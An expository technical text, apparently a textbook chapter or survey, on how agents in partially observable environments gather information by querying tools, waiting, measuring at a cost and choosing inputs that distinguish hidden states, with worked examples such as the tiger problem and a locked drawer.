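A read-only command, such as listing the files in a folder, returns information without changing the folder. Queries like this are the closest thing to a pure sensing action, but they still take time and often cost money. For a language model, the answers also take up space in the context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns that frequent status checks fill this space with redundant answers and make the model's reasoning worse.

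In a POMDP, a tool's answer is an observation, so it can be wrong with some probability. In the tiger problem, two matching sounds raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.97 because their errors are independent. Errors in a tool's answers are often not independent. If a database has the right entry 85% of the time, the first answer raises the belief to 0.85, but asking again returns the same entry, so the belief should stay at 0.85. To reach 0.97, the agent needs a second source whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

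An answer can also be out of date. Suppose a server is either up or down and switches between the two with probability p every hour. If a status page was right with probability r when someone wrote it, the probability that it is still right k hours later is

½ + (r − ½)(1 − 2p)ᵏ

This is the prediction step of the belief update, applied once for each hour. With r = 0.95 and p = 0.05, the page is right with probability 0.66 after ten hours and 0.52 after thirty. An agent that treats the page as fresh will be far too confident in it.

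*When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that asks for help when it is uncertain. The agent plays FrozenLake, a small grid game where it must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. It learned the game by reinforcement learning on one set of maps, then played on others. Before each move, a program runs the agent's neural network 100 times with random parts switched off, which gives 100 slightly different sets of probabilities for the next move. The program adds a measure of how much these sets differ to a measure of how evenly, on average, they spread probability across the possible moves. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the program describes the situation and the agent's preferred move to a language model, and the agent makes the move the model recommends.

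Asking a language model didn't help the agent on new maps of the same size as its training maps. On six-by-six maps, the agent alone reached the goal in 93% of attempts, and no language model improved on that. On eight-by-eight maps, it scored 79% alone and 71% with a 3-billion-parameter language model. Asking was more useful on a different kind of map from those the agent had trained on, where the agent and language model together scored up to 95%.

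Monteiro and colleagues tuned the threshold for asking separately for different language models and map sizes; the agent did not learn when to ask. The tuned thresholds reflect how reliable each model was. Models of 3 to 14 billion parameters needed thresholds above 0.9, which suppressed most of their unreliable advice. For the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, the best threshold for one map size was 0.12. At that threshold, the agent asked at nearly every step and still scored 89%.

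The way the program measures uncertainty has a drawback. If p̄(a) is the probability of move a averaged over the 100 runs, the two measures add up to

−Σₐ p̄(a) ln p̄(a)

which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. This sum cannot distinguish an agent that doesn't know which move is safe from one that has two equally good moves. At a fork with two equally short routes, an even split gives an entropy of 0.69. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 would ask for help there, although either choice is fine.

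The language model's answer in this experiment is also advice about what to do, not a report about the hidden state. To the extent that the model receives only what the agent can already observe, querying it is epistemic in the computational sense, whereas a web search or a status check can be epistemic in the evidential sense.

When an agent asks a person a clarifying question, the hidden state is what that person wants. The answer may be wrong because the person misunderstood the question or hasn't yet decided. An agent can also find out by watching the person. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* describes a robot assistant in a factory that must infer which of several products a worker is assembling. Watching avoids interrupting the worker, but the robot may have to wait until the worker does something that only one product requires.

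### Waiting

An agent can learn by doing nothing if the hidden state produces signals on its own and the agent is watching for them. Suppose that a faulty machine flashes a warning light with probability 5% at each step. The probability of seeing at least one flash in n steps is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This passes one half after 14 steps. After 60 steps it is about 95%, and the agent has done nothing except watch.

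If the agent doesn't know whether the machine is faulty, seeing no flash is also evidence. Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to a fault, and that a healthy machine never flashes.

| Steps waited | Chance of a flash by now, if there is a fault | Belief in a fault, if there has been no flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 14 | 51% | 0.33 |
| 30 | 79% | 0.18 |
| 60 | 95% | 0.04 |

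A single flash proves that the fault is present, and each step without a flash makes it less likely. Waiting 60 steps removes 0.86 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty on average.

A designer therefore can't keep the fault secret by banning particular actions, since the agent needs none of them to discover it. The designer would have to hide the light or limit the agent's time. Keeping the chance of a flash below 10% would allow the agent only two steps.

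An agent learns from a silent sensor only if the sensor is in the right place. In an example from *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, an observer can put one monitor on a map to find out which of two goals someone is walking to. A monitor on a square that lies on the best routes to both goals will almost certainly go off, but the observer learns very little from it. A square on the route to only one goal is better. Suppose a walker crosses that square with probability 0.9 on the way to the first goal and 0.1 on the way to the second. If the monitor is still silent after the walker should have passed, the observer's belief in the second goal rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

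Agents sometimes wait for reasons other than gaining information. In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained agents to wait as much as possible without doing worse at their task, and the agents switch off their sensors while they wait. In one task, an agent has to make and serve soup that takes 18 steps to cook. It learned to finish in 33 steps, including two five-step waits. A single 15-step wait would have required fewer decisions, but the task would have taken at least 37 steps, because the agent uses part of the cooking time to fetch a dish.

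The soup agent learns nothing by waiting, since it can already see how many cooking steps remain. Watson and colleagues point out that without this countdown, an agent with no memory could not learn when to wait. An agent that could count steps would know that the soup was ready after 18, even with its sensors off. Its uncertainty would fall because it could predict the soup's state, as with a reset button, not because it had observed anything.

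Waiting is often useful in combination with another epistemic action. She and colleagues gave language models a simulated computer cluster in which a command has just started a job. The model can sleep for a time that it chooses, then run a check that returns only "pending" or "done". There are three kinds of job, which take 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average. The score, which the model should keep low, is

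N · exp((T_c − T) / T)

where N is the number of checks, T is the time the job takes and T_c is the time at which the model confirms that it has finished. One perfectly timed check scores 1. A second check doubles the score, and so does confirming the job about 69% late.

The models' weights did not change, but each prompt included a summary of the previous round, so a model could adjust over 12 rounds. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them based on how long the jobs took. GPT-5.1 was close to the right times from the start. Qwen3-next slept for 60 seconds every time, which scored well only because 60 seconds happened to be long enough for all three jobs. The prompt had recommended starting with a cautious wait and reducing it, so Gemini and Claude may have been following instructions more than discovering a strategy.

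The environment can change while an agent waits, even though the agent applies no force. Soup can burn, and a patient under observation can get worse. Watson and colleagues also tried a task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, and even short waits made the agent slower to finish.

### Actions that set the chance of an observation

In the warning-light example, the agent has the same 5% chance of a signal whatever it does. In the model by Ryabchenko and Mou, the chance of seeing the state is β(a), which depends on the action a. After n actions, the probability of at least one observation is

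1 − (1 − β(a₁)) · (1 − β(a₂)) · … · (1 − β(aₙ))

If every action has β = 0.05, as in the warning light example, the agent needs about 60 steps to reach 95%. If it has an action with β = 0.5, it needs five steps.

Between observations, the agent needs to remember only the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since, because it can work out its belief from these with the transition rule. Call this record x, and let xa be the same record with action a added. The rewards stay hidden too until the next observation, which also gives their total. The best achievable return from x is then

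V(x) = maxₐ { r(x, a) + γ · β(a) · E[V(s′)] + γ · (1 − β(a)) · V(xa) }

The first term is the expected immediate reward. The second applies when the agent sees the new state s′ and can plan from there, and the third applies when it sees nothing and has to continue from a longer record. The difference between E[V(s′)] and V(xa) is the benefit of seeing the state, which the next section calculates for other problems. An action with a poor immediate reward can still be best if its β is high and this difference is large.

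Since the agent learns nothing between observations, it can choose a sequence of actions each time it sees the state and follow that sequence until the next observation. Ryabchenko and Mou built a learning algorithm on this idea and tested it on two small problems with six positions along a river. In the first, the largest reward is at the upstream end, so the best policy is to swim upstream from every position. The algorithm found this policy in every setting they tried, and found it faster when observations were rare, because it committed to longer stretches of swimming and explored further. In the second problem, the reward is in the middle, and the current carries the agent away from it. The agent has to know where it is to correct its course, and it earned more reward when observations were frequent.

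Frequent observations are therefore useful only when the best action depends on the hidden state. The experiments don't show whether a learner would choose an action for what it reveals, because within each run every action had the same β. The model is also simpler than most of the cases above. Its observations are always complete and correct, whereas a poke reveals only some properties and a tool can return a wrong answer. The chance of an observation depends only on the current action, but what a camera shows also depends on where earlier actions pointed it.

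This dependence on earlier actions makes it harder to restrict actions one at a time, because removing one action may also remove most of the information that another, permitted action would have provided. For example, a status check is of little use to an agent that isn't allowed to wait, because the check will keep returning "pending".

| Action | Does it disturb the state? | Can the agent repeat it? | Does its yield depend on earlier actions? |
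|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a sensor | Usually only the position of the sensor, or of the robot that carries it | Yes, but a second look at an unchanged scene adds little | Yes, on where the sensor is already pointing and what the agent has seen |
| Probing an object | Yes, and it may change the hidden property itself | Only while the object is intact and within reach | Yes, because each probe starts from where the last one left the object |
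| Querying a tool or a person | Not if the query is read-only, though it may interrupt a person | Yes, but the same source may repeat the same mistake | Often: a status check depends on when the job started, while a lookup of a fixed fact does not |
| Waiting | The agent changes nothing, but the world moves on | Yes, until time runs out | Yes, on whether a sensor is in the right place and whether the process has started |

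## What an observation is worth, and what it costs

An agent should make an observation only if the better decisions it allows would raise the agent's return by more than making the observation lowers it. The increase from better decisions is called the value of information. It is easily confused with information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty.

### Value of information and information gain

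The value of information is the rise in expected return from being able to decide after an observation instead of before it. For a single decision, and an observation that leaves the state as it was, the formula is

VOI = Σₒ Pr(o | b) · maxₐ r(b′ₒ, a) − maxₐ r(b, a)

Here r(b, a) is the expected reward of action a under belief b, and b′ₒ is the belief after observation o. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) traces the idea to Ronald Howard, who asked in 1966 how much reward a decision maker would give up to have a clairvoyant remove the uncertainty.

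The formula for information gain measures uncertainty by the entropy H:

IG = H(b) − Σₒ Pr(o | b) · H(b′ₒ), where H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log b(s)

Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If the action also changes the state, the prediction b̄ replaces b, as in the fragile box example.

Only the first formula includes the rewards, so an observation can carry a lot of information and still be worth nothing. Seeing how a coin landed in the next room gives the tiger agent one bit, but that bit has no value because the agent would do the same thing after heads as after tails.

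Even information about the tiger's location can be worth nothing. Suppose the agent plays once and may leave without opening a door, for a return of 0. It can listen for an ordinary sound, which indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time, or use a microphone fixed to the left door. The microphone picks up a growl half the time if the tiger is on the left, and nothing if the tiger is on the right. The table ignores any penalty for using either source.

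| Source | Information gain about the tiger | Value if the tiger costs 100 | Value if the tiger costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the next room | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Left-door microphone | 0.31 bits | 2.5 | 5 |
| One ordinary sound | 0.39 bits | 0 | 7 |
| Sight of the tiger | 1 bit | 10 | 10 |

The ordinary sound carries more bits than the microphone, but it is worth less when the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 100, because it never makes the agent sure enough to open a door. A growl in the microphone proves that the tiger is on the left, so a quarter of the time the agent can safely collect 10. When the penalty is only 10, an 85% chance of being right is enough to justify opening a door, and the ordinary sound is the better source.

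Free information can't lower the expected return of a single ideal decision maker, because the agent could always ignore the observation and do what it would have done anyway. A particular observation may still mislead it. This holds only if making the observation doesn't itself reduce the return or change anything, the agent knows how reliable the observation is, and nobody else reacts to the agent's having it. The FrozenLake agent that did worse after asking a small language model for help did not meet these conditions, because it followed the advice without weighing its reliability.

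The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 when one source of observations is at least as good as another for every decision. Source A has this property if, and only if, one could imitate source B by taking A's signal and adding noise, without looking at the state again:

P_B(y | s) = Σₓ K(y | x) · P_A(x | s)

K is the rule for adding noise, and it may depend on the signal x but not on the state s. For example, reversing a sound with probability 2/7 lowers its accuracy from 85% to 65%, and no agent with correct beliefs would prefer the less accurate sound. In most pairs of sources, such as the ordinary sound and the microphone, neither can be turned into the other by adding noise, so the better source depends on the rewards.

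An information limit that censors each observation always passes Blackwell's test, so it can never raise an ideal agent's expected return if the permitted actions stay the same.

### One listen or two

With leaving allowed and no discount, the tiger problem shows why an agent may need to plan several observations together. Opening a door at once loses 45 points on average, so an agent that can't listen should leave. After one sound, the better door still returns

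0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

so the agent should leave whatever it has heard. The sound can't change its decision, and listening has cost it 1 point. To justify opening a door, the belief must exceed 100/110, or about 0.91.

Two matching sounds raise the belief to 0.97, which is enough. They match with probability 0.745, made up of 0.7225 for two correct sounds and 0.0225 for two wrong ones. If the agent listens twice, opens a door only when the sounds agree and otherwise leaves, it earns

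0.7225 × 10 − 0.0225 × 100 − 2 = 4.975 − 2 ≈ 2.98

| | One listen | Two listens |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.39 bits | 0.60 bits |
| Chance that the best guess is right | 85% | 85% |
| Value of the sounds, before the charge | 0 | 4.975 |
| Return after the charge | −1 | 2.975 |

The second sound gives the agent fewer bits of information than the first, but the sounds have value only once the agent has heard both. An agent that looks only one step ahead sees that the first listen has no value and lowers its reward by 1, so it leaves and forgoes the 2.98.

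The agent can do better still if it keeps listening when the sounds disagree. If it listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, it earns 3.99 on average. If it waits for a lead of three, it earns 5.16, the best possible average. In the endlessly repeated game, the best lead was two because each extra listen also delays the next prize.

The same problem arises when a program gathers facts one at a time before making a prediction, as a doctor orders tests before a diagnosis. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) describes a common one-step rule that scores each fact by its information gain about the answer minus its cost, takes the fact with the highest score, and stops when no score is positive. Counting bits instead of points can help in the tiger problem, where the first sound has a positive gain. But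 the survey points out that two facts may each be uninformative alone and yet determine the answer together. Suppose a lock opens only if two hidden switches match, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Seeing one switch gives 0 bits about the lock, while seeing both gives 1 bit, so the rule stops before looking at either.

Observations have diminishing returns if an observation never becomes more useful because of what the agent has already seen. In that case, a one-step rule that picks the observation with the greatest improvement per unit of cost is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. The tiger problem does not meet this condition, because the second sound is worth more than the first. Aronsson and colleagues report that the one-step rule still often performs well in practice, and that finding the best plan is intractable except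 in a few simple kinds of problem.

### QMDP and the free wait

Another shortcut makes the opposite mistake. The one-step agent assumes that it will get no further observations after the next one. QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling published in 1995, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. It first solves the ordinary Markov decision process in which the agent can see the state, which gives a value Q_MDP(s, a) for each action in each state. It then averages these values over the current belief and picks

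argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) · Q_MDP(s, a)

An agent that could see the tiger would always earn 10. QMDP therefore assigns 10 to any harmless action that delays the decision, less whatever the action costs. Suppose the agent can also do nothing for a step, free of charge. At even odds, the values are:

| Action | Value according to QMDP |
|---|---|
| Open either door | −45 |
| Leave | 0 |
| Listen | −1 + 10 = 9 |
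| Do nothing | 0 + 10 = 10 |

QMDP does nothing, so its belief stays at 0.5 and it makes the same choice at every later step. Each time, its calculation assumes that the tiger's position will become known without listening. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it reduces the values of listening and doing nothing by the same amount.

Without the free action, QMDP would happen to follow the best plan, which is to listen until one side leads by three. At that point, opening a door is worth 9.40, more than the 9 QMDP assigns to listening. But QMDP never uses the observation rule when it picks an action, so it would value listening at 9 even if the sounds were random. It would listen only because that is the way to delay with the smallest penalty, and its listening would not be epistemic by the test of withholding the observation.

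QMDP does account for the agent's current uncertainty. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe this as hedging for one step. When the agent is very uncertain, QMDP favours an action that is tolerable in every likely state over one that is excellent in some and disastrous in others. The notes add that hedging may not be enough when the agent has to give up reward to get information. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, make the same criticism but say that QMDP can work surprisingly well. It should work well when useful observations arrive whatever the agent does. In some linear problems with Gaussian noise, for instance, all actions are equally informative, so QMDP loses nothing by ignoring the value of information.

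The two assumptions also give lower and upper limits on the true value. In the tiger problem, an agent that will never observe anything can earn 0, and one that will soon see everything can earn 10. The best plan with the real sounds earns 5.16.

### Ways to make an agent look

The most direct way is to plan over beliefs. The agent treats its belief as the state and solves

V(b) = maxₐ { r(b, a) + γ · Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) · V(b′ₒ) }

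The sum runs over what the agent might observe and how it would respond, so the value of observing includes any improvement in later decisions, even those several steps away. The designer doesn't have to add a reward for observing, but exact planning is practical only in small problems.

Wei measures the value of information by comparing V with the value of an open-loop plan, which is computed by replacing the sum with γ · V_open(b̄). The open-loop planner predicts how the state will change but assumes it can't update its belief later. Its value is never higher than V. In the tiger problem, the difference is the full 5.16 points, because the open-loop planner leaves at once.

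Wei also shows that information gain puts a ceiling on the advantage of being able to update after the next observation. If g is the gain in nats and R_max is the largest reward or penalty, the ceiling is

R_max · √(2g) / (1 − γ)

An observation that provides no information therefore has no value. The ceiling is a poor guide to whether an informative observation is useful. For a single decision, the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out, and the formula allows one sound in the tiger problem to be worth up to 74 points, but the sound's actual value is 0.

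#### Rewards defined on beliefs

A designer can also reward the agent for knowing things by using a ρ-POMDP, in which the reward depends on the agent's belief b as well as the state and action. The reward might be the negative entropy −H(b), which is highest when the agent is certain, even if it was certain from the start. It might instead be the information gain of each action, which rewards the agent for becoming more certain, so the agent must start with some doubt to earn it. Wei warns that an information-gain reward may distract an agent from its task.

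The coin in the next room can cause such a distraction. If someone tosses it again every minute and the agent can watch without penalty, a reward for all information gain gives the agent one bit a minute indefinitely, while learning the tiger's position can yield at most one bit in total. The designer can avoid this by rewarding only information about the tiger, but then has to know in advance which hidden facts matter.

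#### Prediction rewards

Entropy is hard to calculate when the agent has no explicit belief. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, replace it with a reward of 1 when the agent correctly guesses a chosen hidden fact and 0 when it is wrong. The expected reward for the best guess is the largest probability in the belief. Once a constant has been added, this never exceeds the negative entropy and falls short of it by at most

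ln(e + n − 1) − 1 nats

where n is the number of possible answers. With two answers the shortfall is at most 0.31, while entropy itself can range from 0 to 0.69. With fifty answers it can be as large as 2.95, out of a range of 3.91, so the guarantee becomes weak. Offering the agent a choice of bets with different stakes, including the option to abstain, makes the approximation as close as the designer wants.

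Satsangi and colleagues built a system with two neural networks. One chooses where to look, and the other predicts the hidden fact from the resulting observations. The first earns a reward whenever the second is right. They tested the system on recordings of people in a shopping mall, where it had to choose one of ten cameras at each step and identify which cell of a 50-by-50 grid a person was in. It tracked people better than a system that chose cameras at random and one rewarded for pointing a camera at the person. A particle filter with 1,500 particles scored less than half as much. In another test, the system uncovered images of handwritten digits one patch at a time and usually recognized the digit after one or two patches.

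This method needs training data in which the hidden fact is known. It also rewards accuracy regardless of what the agent will do with the answer. In the tiger problem, a second sound leaves the average chance of a correct guess at 85%, so an agent that looks only one step ahead gains nothing under this reward by listening again. But it needs the second sound, because after only one, opening either door has a negative expected reward.

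#### Expected free energy

Active inference agents choose actions with low expected free energy, G(a). Its pragmatic term favours observations the agent prefers, which have high probability under p\*, and its epistemic term is the information gain in nats.

The two terms can be added only because the designer has turned preferences into probabilities. If p\*(o) is proportional to exp(λR(o)), where R(o) is the reward attached to an observation, then ranking actions by −G is the same as ranking them by

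expected reward + (1/λ) · information gain

One nat is therefore worth 1/λ points. The choice of λ matters a good deal in the tiger problem. An agent that applies this score one step at a time listens for the first sound, which provides 0.27 nats, only if a nat is worth at least 3.7 points. The second sound provides about 0.145 nats, so the agent listens again only if a nat is worth at least 6.9 points. At 5 points per nat, it listens once and leaves, losing 1 point. At 7, it listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, and earns 3.99 points. If the designer multiplied all the rewards and penalties by ten, the number of points per nat would also need to be ten times larger.

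Wei asks how close such an agent comes to the optimal policy for a POMDP. The usual form of expected free energy evaluates a sequence of actions with open-loop predictions, so it leaves out the agent's ability to respond to what it sees later. Wei's idea is that the information term compensates for this omission. The evidence is a pair of worst-case limits on how much return each planner loses compared with the optimal policy:

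- open-loop planner: ε / (1 − γ) + (C + 1) · γ · R_max · g / (1 − γ)²
- expected free energy: the same, minus (C + 1) · g / (1 − γ)

In these formulas, g is the average information gain under the optimal policy, C limits how much more often the planner reaches any situation than the optimal policy does, and ε measures how poorly the open-loop planner rates the optimal policy's actions. The information term lowers the limit slightly. With γ = 0.95 and rewards no larger than 1, it removes about 5% of the second part, and a smaller share when rewards are larger.

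The proof also depends on strong assumptions. One is that expected free energy rates the optimal policy's actions at least as well as the open-loop planner does, which is close to what one would like to prove. Another is that every step provides at least 2 nats of information. The tiger problem can't meet this requirement, because a hidden state with two equally likely values contains only 0.69 nats. Meeting it would take at least eight possible states and new uncertainty at every step. The result makes expected free energy a plausible approximation to optimal planning, but doesn't show that it performs better on ordinary problems.

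In a newer version, called sophisticated active inference, the agent does take future belief updates into account. Wei points out that this changes the role of the information term. The planner already values an observation for the rewards it will bring, and the term adds further value for the same observation. Such an agent may gather more information than its task justifies unless the designer gives reward enough weight.

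### Paying for measurements

In many practical problems the agent can choose its ordinary action and its measurement separately, as when an engineer runs a sewer for another year with or without inspecting it. Charging the agent for measurements is also a mild way to limit its actions. If the charge for listening in the tiger problem rises from 1 to about 2.49, the best plan only breaks even, and a charge of 2.50 in effect bans listening.

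Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, trained agents to choose both parts at each step. An agent either pays to see the next state or estimates it from past experience, and it tries to maximize

Σₜ γᵗ · (R(sₜ, aₜ) − C(mₜ))

where C(mₜ) is the charge for measuring at step t. The agents began by measuring often, then relied more and more on their estimates. They earned more than standard learning methods that had to pay for a measurement at every step.

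Nam, Fleming and Brunskill formalized this kind of problem in 2021 as the action-contingent noiselessly observable Markov decision process. Each action is a pair ⟨a, m⟩. The control action a affects the environment, and the measurement choice m affects only what the agent sees. If m = 1, the agent learns the exact state at a cost c. If m = 0, it learns nothing and incurs no cost. In terms of Ryabchenko and Mou's model, the agent can set the chance of an observation to 0 or 1 without changing its control action.

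*Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) identifies a fault in the 2020 method. The method updates its estimates for measuring and not measuring with the same reward and the same next state, but subtracts the charge only from the estimate for measuring. That estimate therefore always ends up lower, and the agent stops measuring even where it should continue. This does no harm in a predictable environment, where a good prediction of the state can replace a measurement. In a random environment, even an agent that knows the rules perfectly may have to keep measuring.

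Their own method, act-then-measure, makes the two choices in order:

1. It chooses the control action with QMDP, as if all uncertainty were about to vanish.
2. It works out whether to measure the result, this time taking the uncertainty into account.

For the second step, they define the measuring value as

MV = −c + γ · Σₛ b̄(s) · [maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_b)]

Here b̄ is the predicted belief, a_b is the action the agent would choose next without measuring, and Q is the expected return. The bracketed term is the return the agent would gain in state s by knowing it was in s. Suppose the next state will be s₀ with probability 0.8 and s₁ with probability 0.2, and each state has a different correct action worth 1. Without measuring, the agent acts as if it were in s₀ and earns 0.8 on average. With a measurement it earns 1 − c, so measuring is worthwhile if c is below 0.2.

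Krale and colleagues prove that act-then-measure loses at most

Σₜ γᵗ · c

compared with the best policy. To see why, imagine an agent that measures at every step and acts on what it sees. It earns as much as an agent with free measurements, less the total charge. The best policy can't beat an agent with free measurements, and act-then-measure does at least as well as the agent that always measures. The limit is useful when measurements are cheap or the task is short. At c = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, it is about 0.26 for a task of six steps but 1 for a task without end.

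The method can lose this much because it ignores the penalty for measuring when it picks a control action. Krale and colleagues give an example with two routes. One leads to a known state, and the other leads to either of two states that the agent can't tell apart without measuring. The second route would yield very slightly more reward if measuring carried no penalty, so the method takes it and then incurs the penalty at every step. A better planner would take the first route, where it doesn't need to measure.

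The experiments used three versions of FrozenLake on a four-by-four map, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.05 per measurement. The table shows the average return after training, with measurement penalties subtracted.

| Method | Moves are predictable | Half the moves go one square too far | Two moves in three go sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-then-measure | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Act-then-measure with simulated practice | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
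| The 2020 method | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| General POMDP planner | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Measuring is useful when the agent's moves sometimes go sideways, but not most of the time. If moves are predictable, no method needs to measure, and if they mostly go sideways, the agent can hardly control where it goes, so knowing its position doesn't help. In the useful range, the two act-then-measure agents took between 2.6 and 3 measurements per game, while the others took none. The general planner should find the best policy given enough computing time, so its low score reflects the difficulty of planning over beliefs. These results are averages over only five training runs, and act-then-measure's performance also dropped quickly on larger maps.

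A learner's memory can matter more than the penalty for measuring. Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let standard deep learning agents skip measurements. An agent that skipped one received the last measured state again, with a flag marking it as out of date. In a task where the agent balances a pole for 200 steps, measuring every time would leave a return of 180, 160 or 140 when the penalty per measurement was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The agents achieved returns of about 190, 180 and 170.

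These are the scores expected from measuring at every second step, which the agents did at all three penalties for measuring. A higher penalty did not make them measure less often because, without a longer memory, they could act on an old measurement for only one step. Agents with recurrent networks, which can carry information from step to step, cut their measurements by more than half. In a simulated moon landing, an agent measured at every step at first, then at every second step, and hardly at all just before touching down.

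### Measurements that do harm later

A fixed charge leaves out damage that appears only after the measurement. A phone app that encourages people to walk may need to ask how committed they feel, but frequent surveys annoy them, and they may then ignore its suggestions. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* separates the two sides of this choice. Let V₁(u) be the best return the agent can expect if it has measured and knows that the hidden state is u. Let V₀(u) be the return if it somehow knew u without having measured, and V₀(b) the return if it has only its belief b. The advantage of measuring is then

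E[V₁(u) − V₀(u)] + (E[V₀(u)] − V₀(b))

The first part is the effect of the measurement on the future, and the second is the value of perfect information. The second part is never negative, but the first can be negative enough to outweigh it. If measuring changes nothing, the first part is zero, and the agent should measure whenever measuring is free.

The researchers tested a learning agent on 42 simulated users, each based on a participant in HeartSteps, a real programme to promote walking. Each day the agent decided whether to send a survey and whether to send a suggestion. When surveys did no harm, an agent that always sent them did best, and the learning agent came close. When surveys did harm, the learning agent clearly did best in some settings, but in others an agent that never sent surveys did better, partly because it didn't have to spend time discovering the harm. The result depended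 on how much harm surveys did and how strongly the right suggestion depended on the user's commitment.

Act-then-measure generally scored lower. It requires a fixed penalty at the moment of measuring, so the researchers had to choose one, and it could not learn from users' later loss of interest. It had to sort continuous quantities into a few categories, which may also have lowered its score.

An agent could also gauge the simulated users' commitment without a survey, for example from how often they went for a walk without a prompt. When the researchers made this signal uninformative, the agent that never sent surveys earned much less reward. An information limit that hid the signal would therefore give an agent a stronger reason to send surveys, and users would have to put up with more of them.

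## Which hidden states a given set of actions can tell apart

Whether an agent can obtain an observation depends only on the environment and the permitted actions, though the observation's value also depends on the rewards. In small environments without noise, we can work out exactly which observations an agent can obtain. The mathematician Edward Moore posed this problem in 1956, in a paper on "gedanken-experiments" (thought experiments) with sequential machines.

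### Moore's experiments

A sequential machine, now usually called a finite-state machine, has a finite number of states. Its current state and the input it receives determine its output and next state. Moore's experimenter has a complete description of the machine but doesn't know its current state, and can only choose inputs and read outputs. This problem is a POMDP without chance or rewards, with inputs as actions and outputs as observations.

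Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs yields the same outputs from both. Otherwise, at least one sequence yields different outputs, and Lee and Yannakakis call it a separating sequence in *Conformance Testing*.

An agent under an action limit can't use every sequence. Mathur (2006), in *Test Generation from Finite State Models*, defines equivalence relative to a chosen set of input sequences, which suits this case. If A′ is the set of permitted inputs, states s and t look alike to the agent for ever when

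λ(s, w) = λ(t, w) for every sequence w of inputs from A′

where λ(s, w) is the sequence of outputs that the machine produces from s. Taking an input out of A′ removes every sequence that contains it, so more states may look alike, but never fewer. An information limit enters the same equation, because the agent then compares the censored outputs f(λ(s, w)) and f(λ(t, w)).

### Two inputs that reveal nothing on their own

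In one example, a drawer has a key in its lock and a display that shows 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. Input x turns the key and input y pulls the handle. The agent sees only the display and can't feel whether the key has worked.

| State | Condition of the drawer | Display | After x | After y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Locked, with the right key | 0 | c | a |
| b | Locked, with the wrong key | 0 | d | b |
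| c | Unlocked but shut | 0 | c | e |
| d | Locked, with the wrong key jammed | 0 | d | d |
| e | Open | 1 | e | e |

If the agent can only turn the key, the display stays at 0 whether the starting state is a or b. If it can only pull the handle, the drawer stays shut in both cases. But if it can do both, turning the key and then pulling the handle shows 1 from a and 0 from b. When a and b are equally likely, each action alone provides 0 bits of information about the starting state, and the two together provide 1 bit.

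Saranakomana (1975), in *Experiments with Finite State Machines*, describes a standard method for finding all the states that look alike. Adapted to a machine with a display, it works as follows:

1. Put states with the same display in the same group.
2. Split a group if some permitted input sends two of its members to different groups.
3. Repeat the second step until no group splits.

With both inputs allowed, the drawer's states start in the groups {a, b, c, d} and {e}. Pulling the handle sends c to e, so c splits off. Turning the key then sends a to c but b to d, so a splits off too. After that, the groups stop changing.

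| Permitted inputs | States that look alike for ever |
|---|---|
| x only | {a, b, c, d}, {e} |
| y only | {a, b, d}, {c}, {e} |
| x and y | {a}, {b, d}, {c}, {e} |

A designer who checked x and y separately would find a and b in the same group both times and could wrongly conclude that permitting both inputs was safe. In the previous section, the agent also had to look at both hidden switches, but looking at one did not change the other. Here, turning the key changes the drawer, so the result of the next pull depends on which key was in the lock. The order matters because pulling before turning reveals nothing about the key.

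For a machine with n states, the method stops after fewer than n rounds, because each round that changes the grouping adds at least one group. So if any input sequence can separate two states, a sequence of at most n − 1 inputs can. A designer can therefore check in finite time whether two states can ever be told apart.

An agent that can take only k actions can't distinguish states that are still grouped together after k rounds. Such states are called k-equivalent. For example, an agent that can turn or pull, but has time for only one action, can't tell a from b.

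No sequence of actions can tell state b from state d, although one key has jammed and the other has not. Any given sequence takes the lock through different internal states depending on whether it starts in b or d, but the display shows the same output in both cases.

### The starting state and the present state

An experimenter can use the outputs from a distinguishing sequence to identify the machine's starting state, and those from a homing sequence to identify its present state. An experimenter who knows the starting state can work out the present one from the machine's description, but often can't work out the starting state from the present one. The table lists what the display shows before the first input and after each one.

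| Starting state | Turn, pull | Pull, turn, pull |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| b or d | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| c | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| e | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

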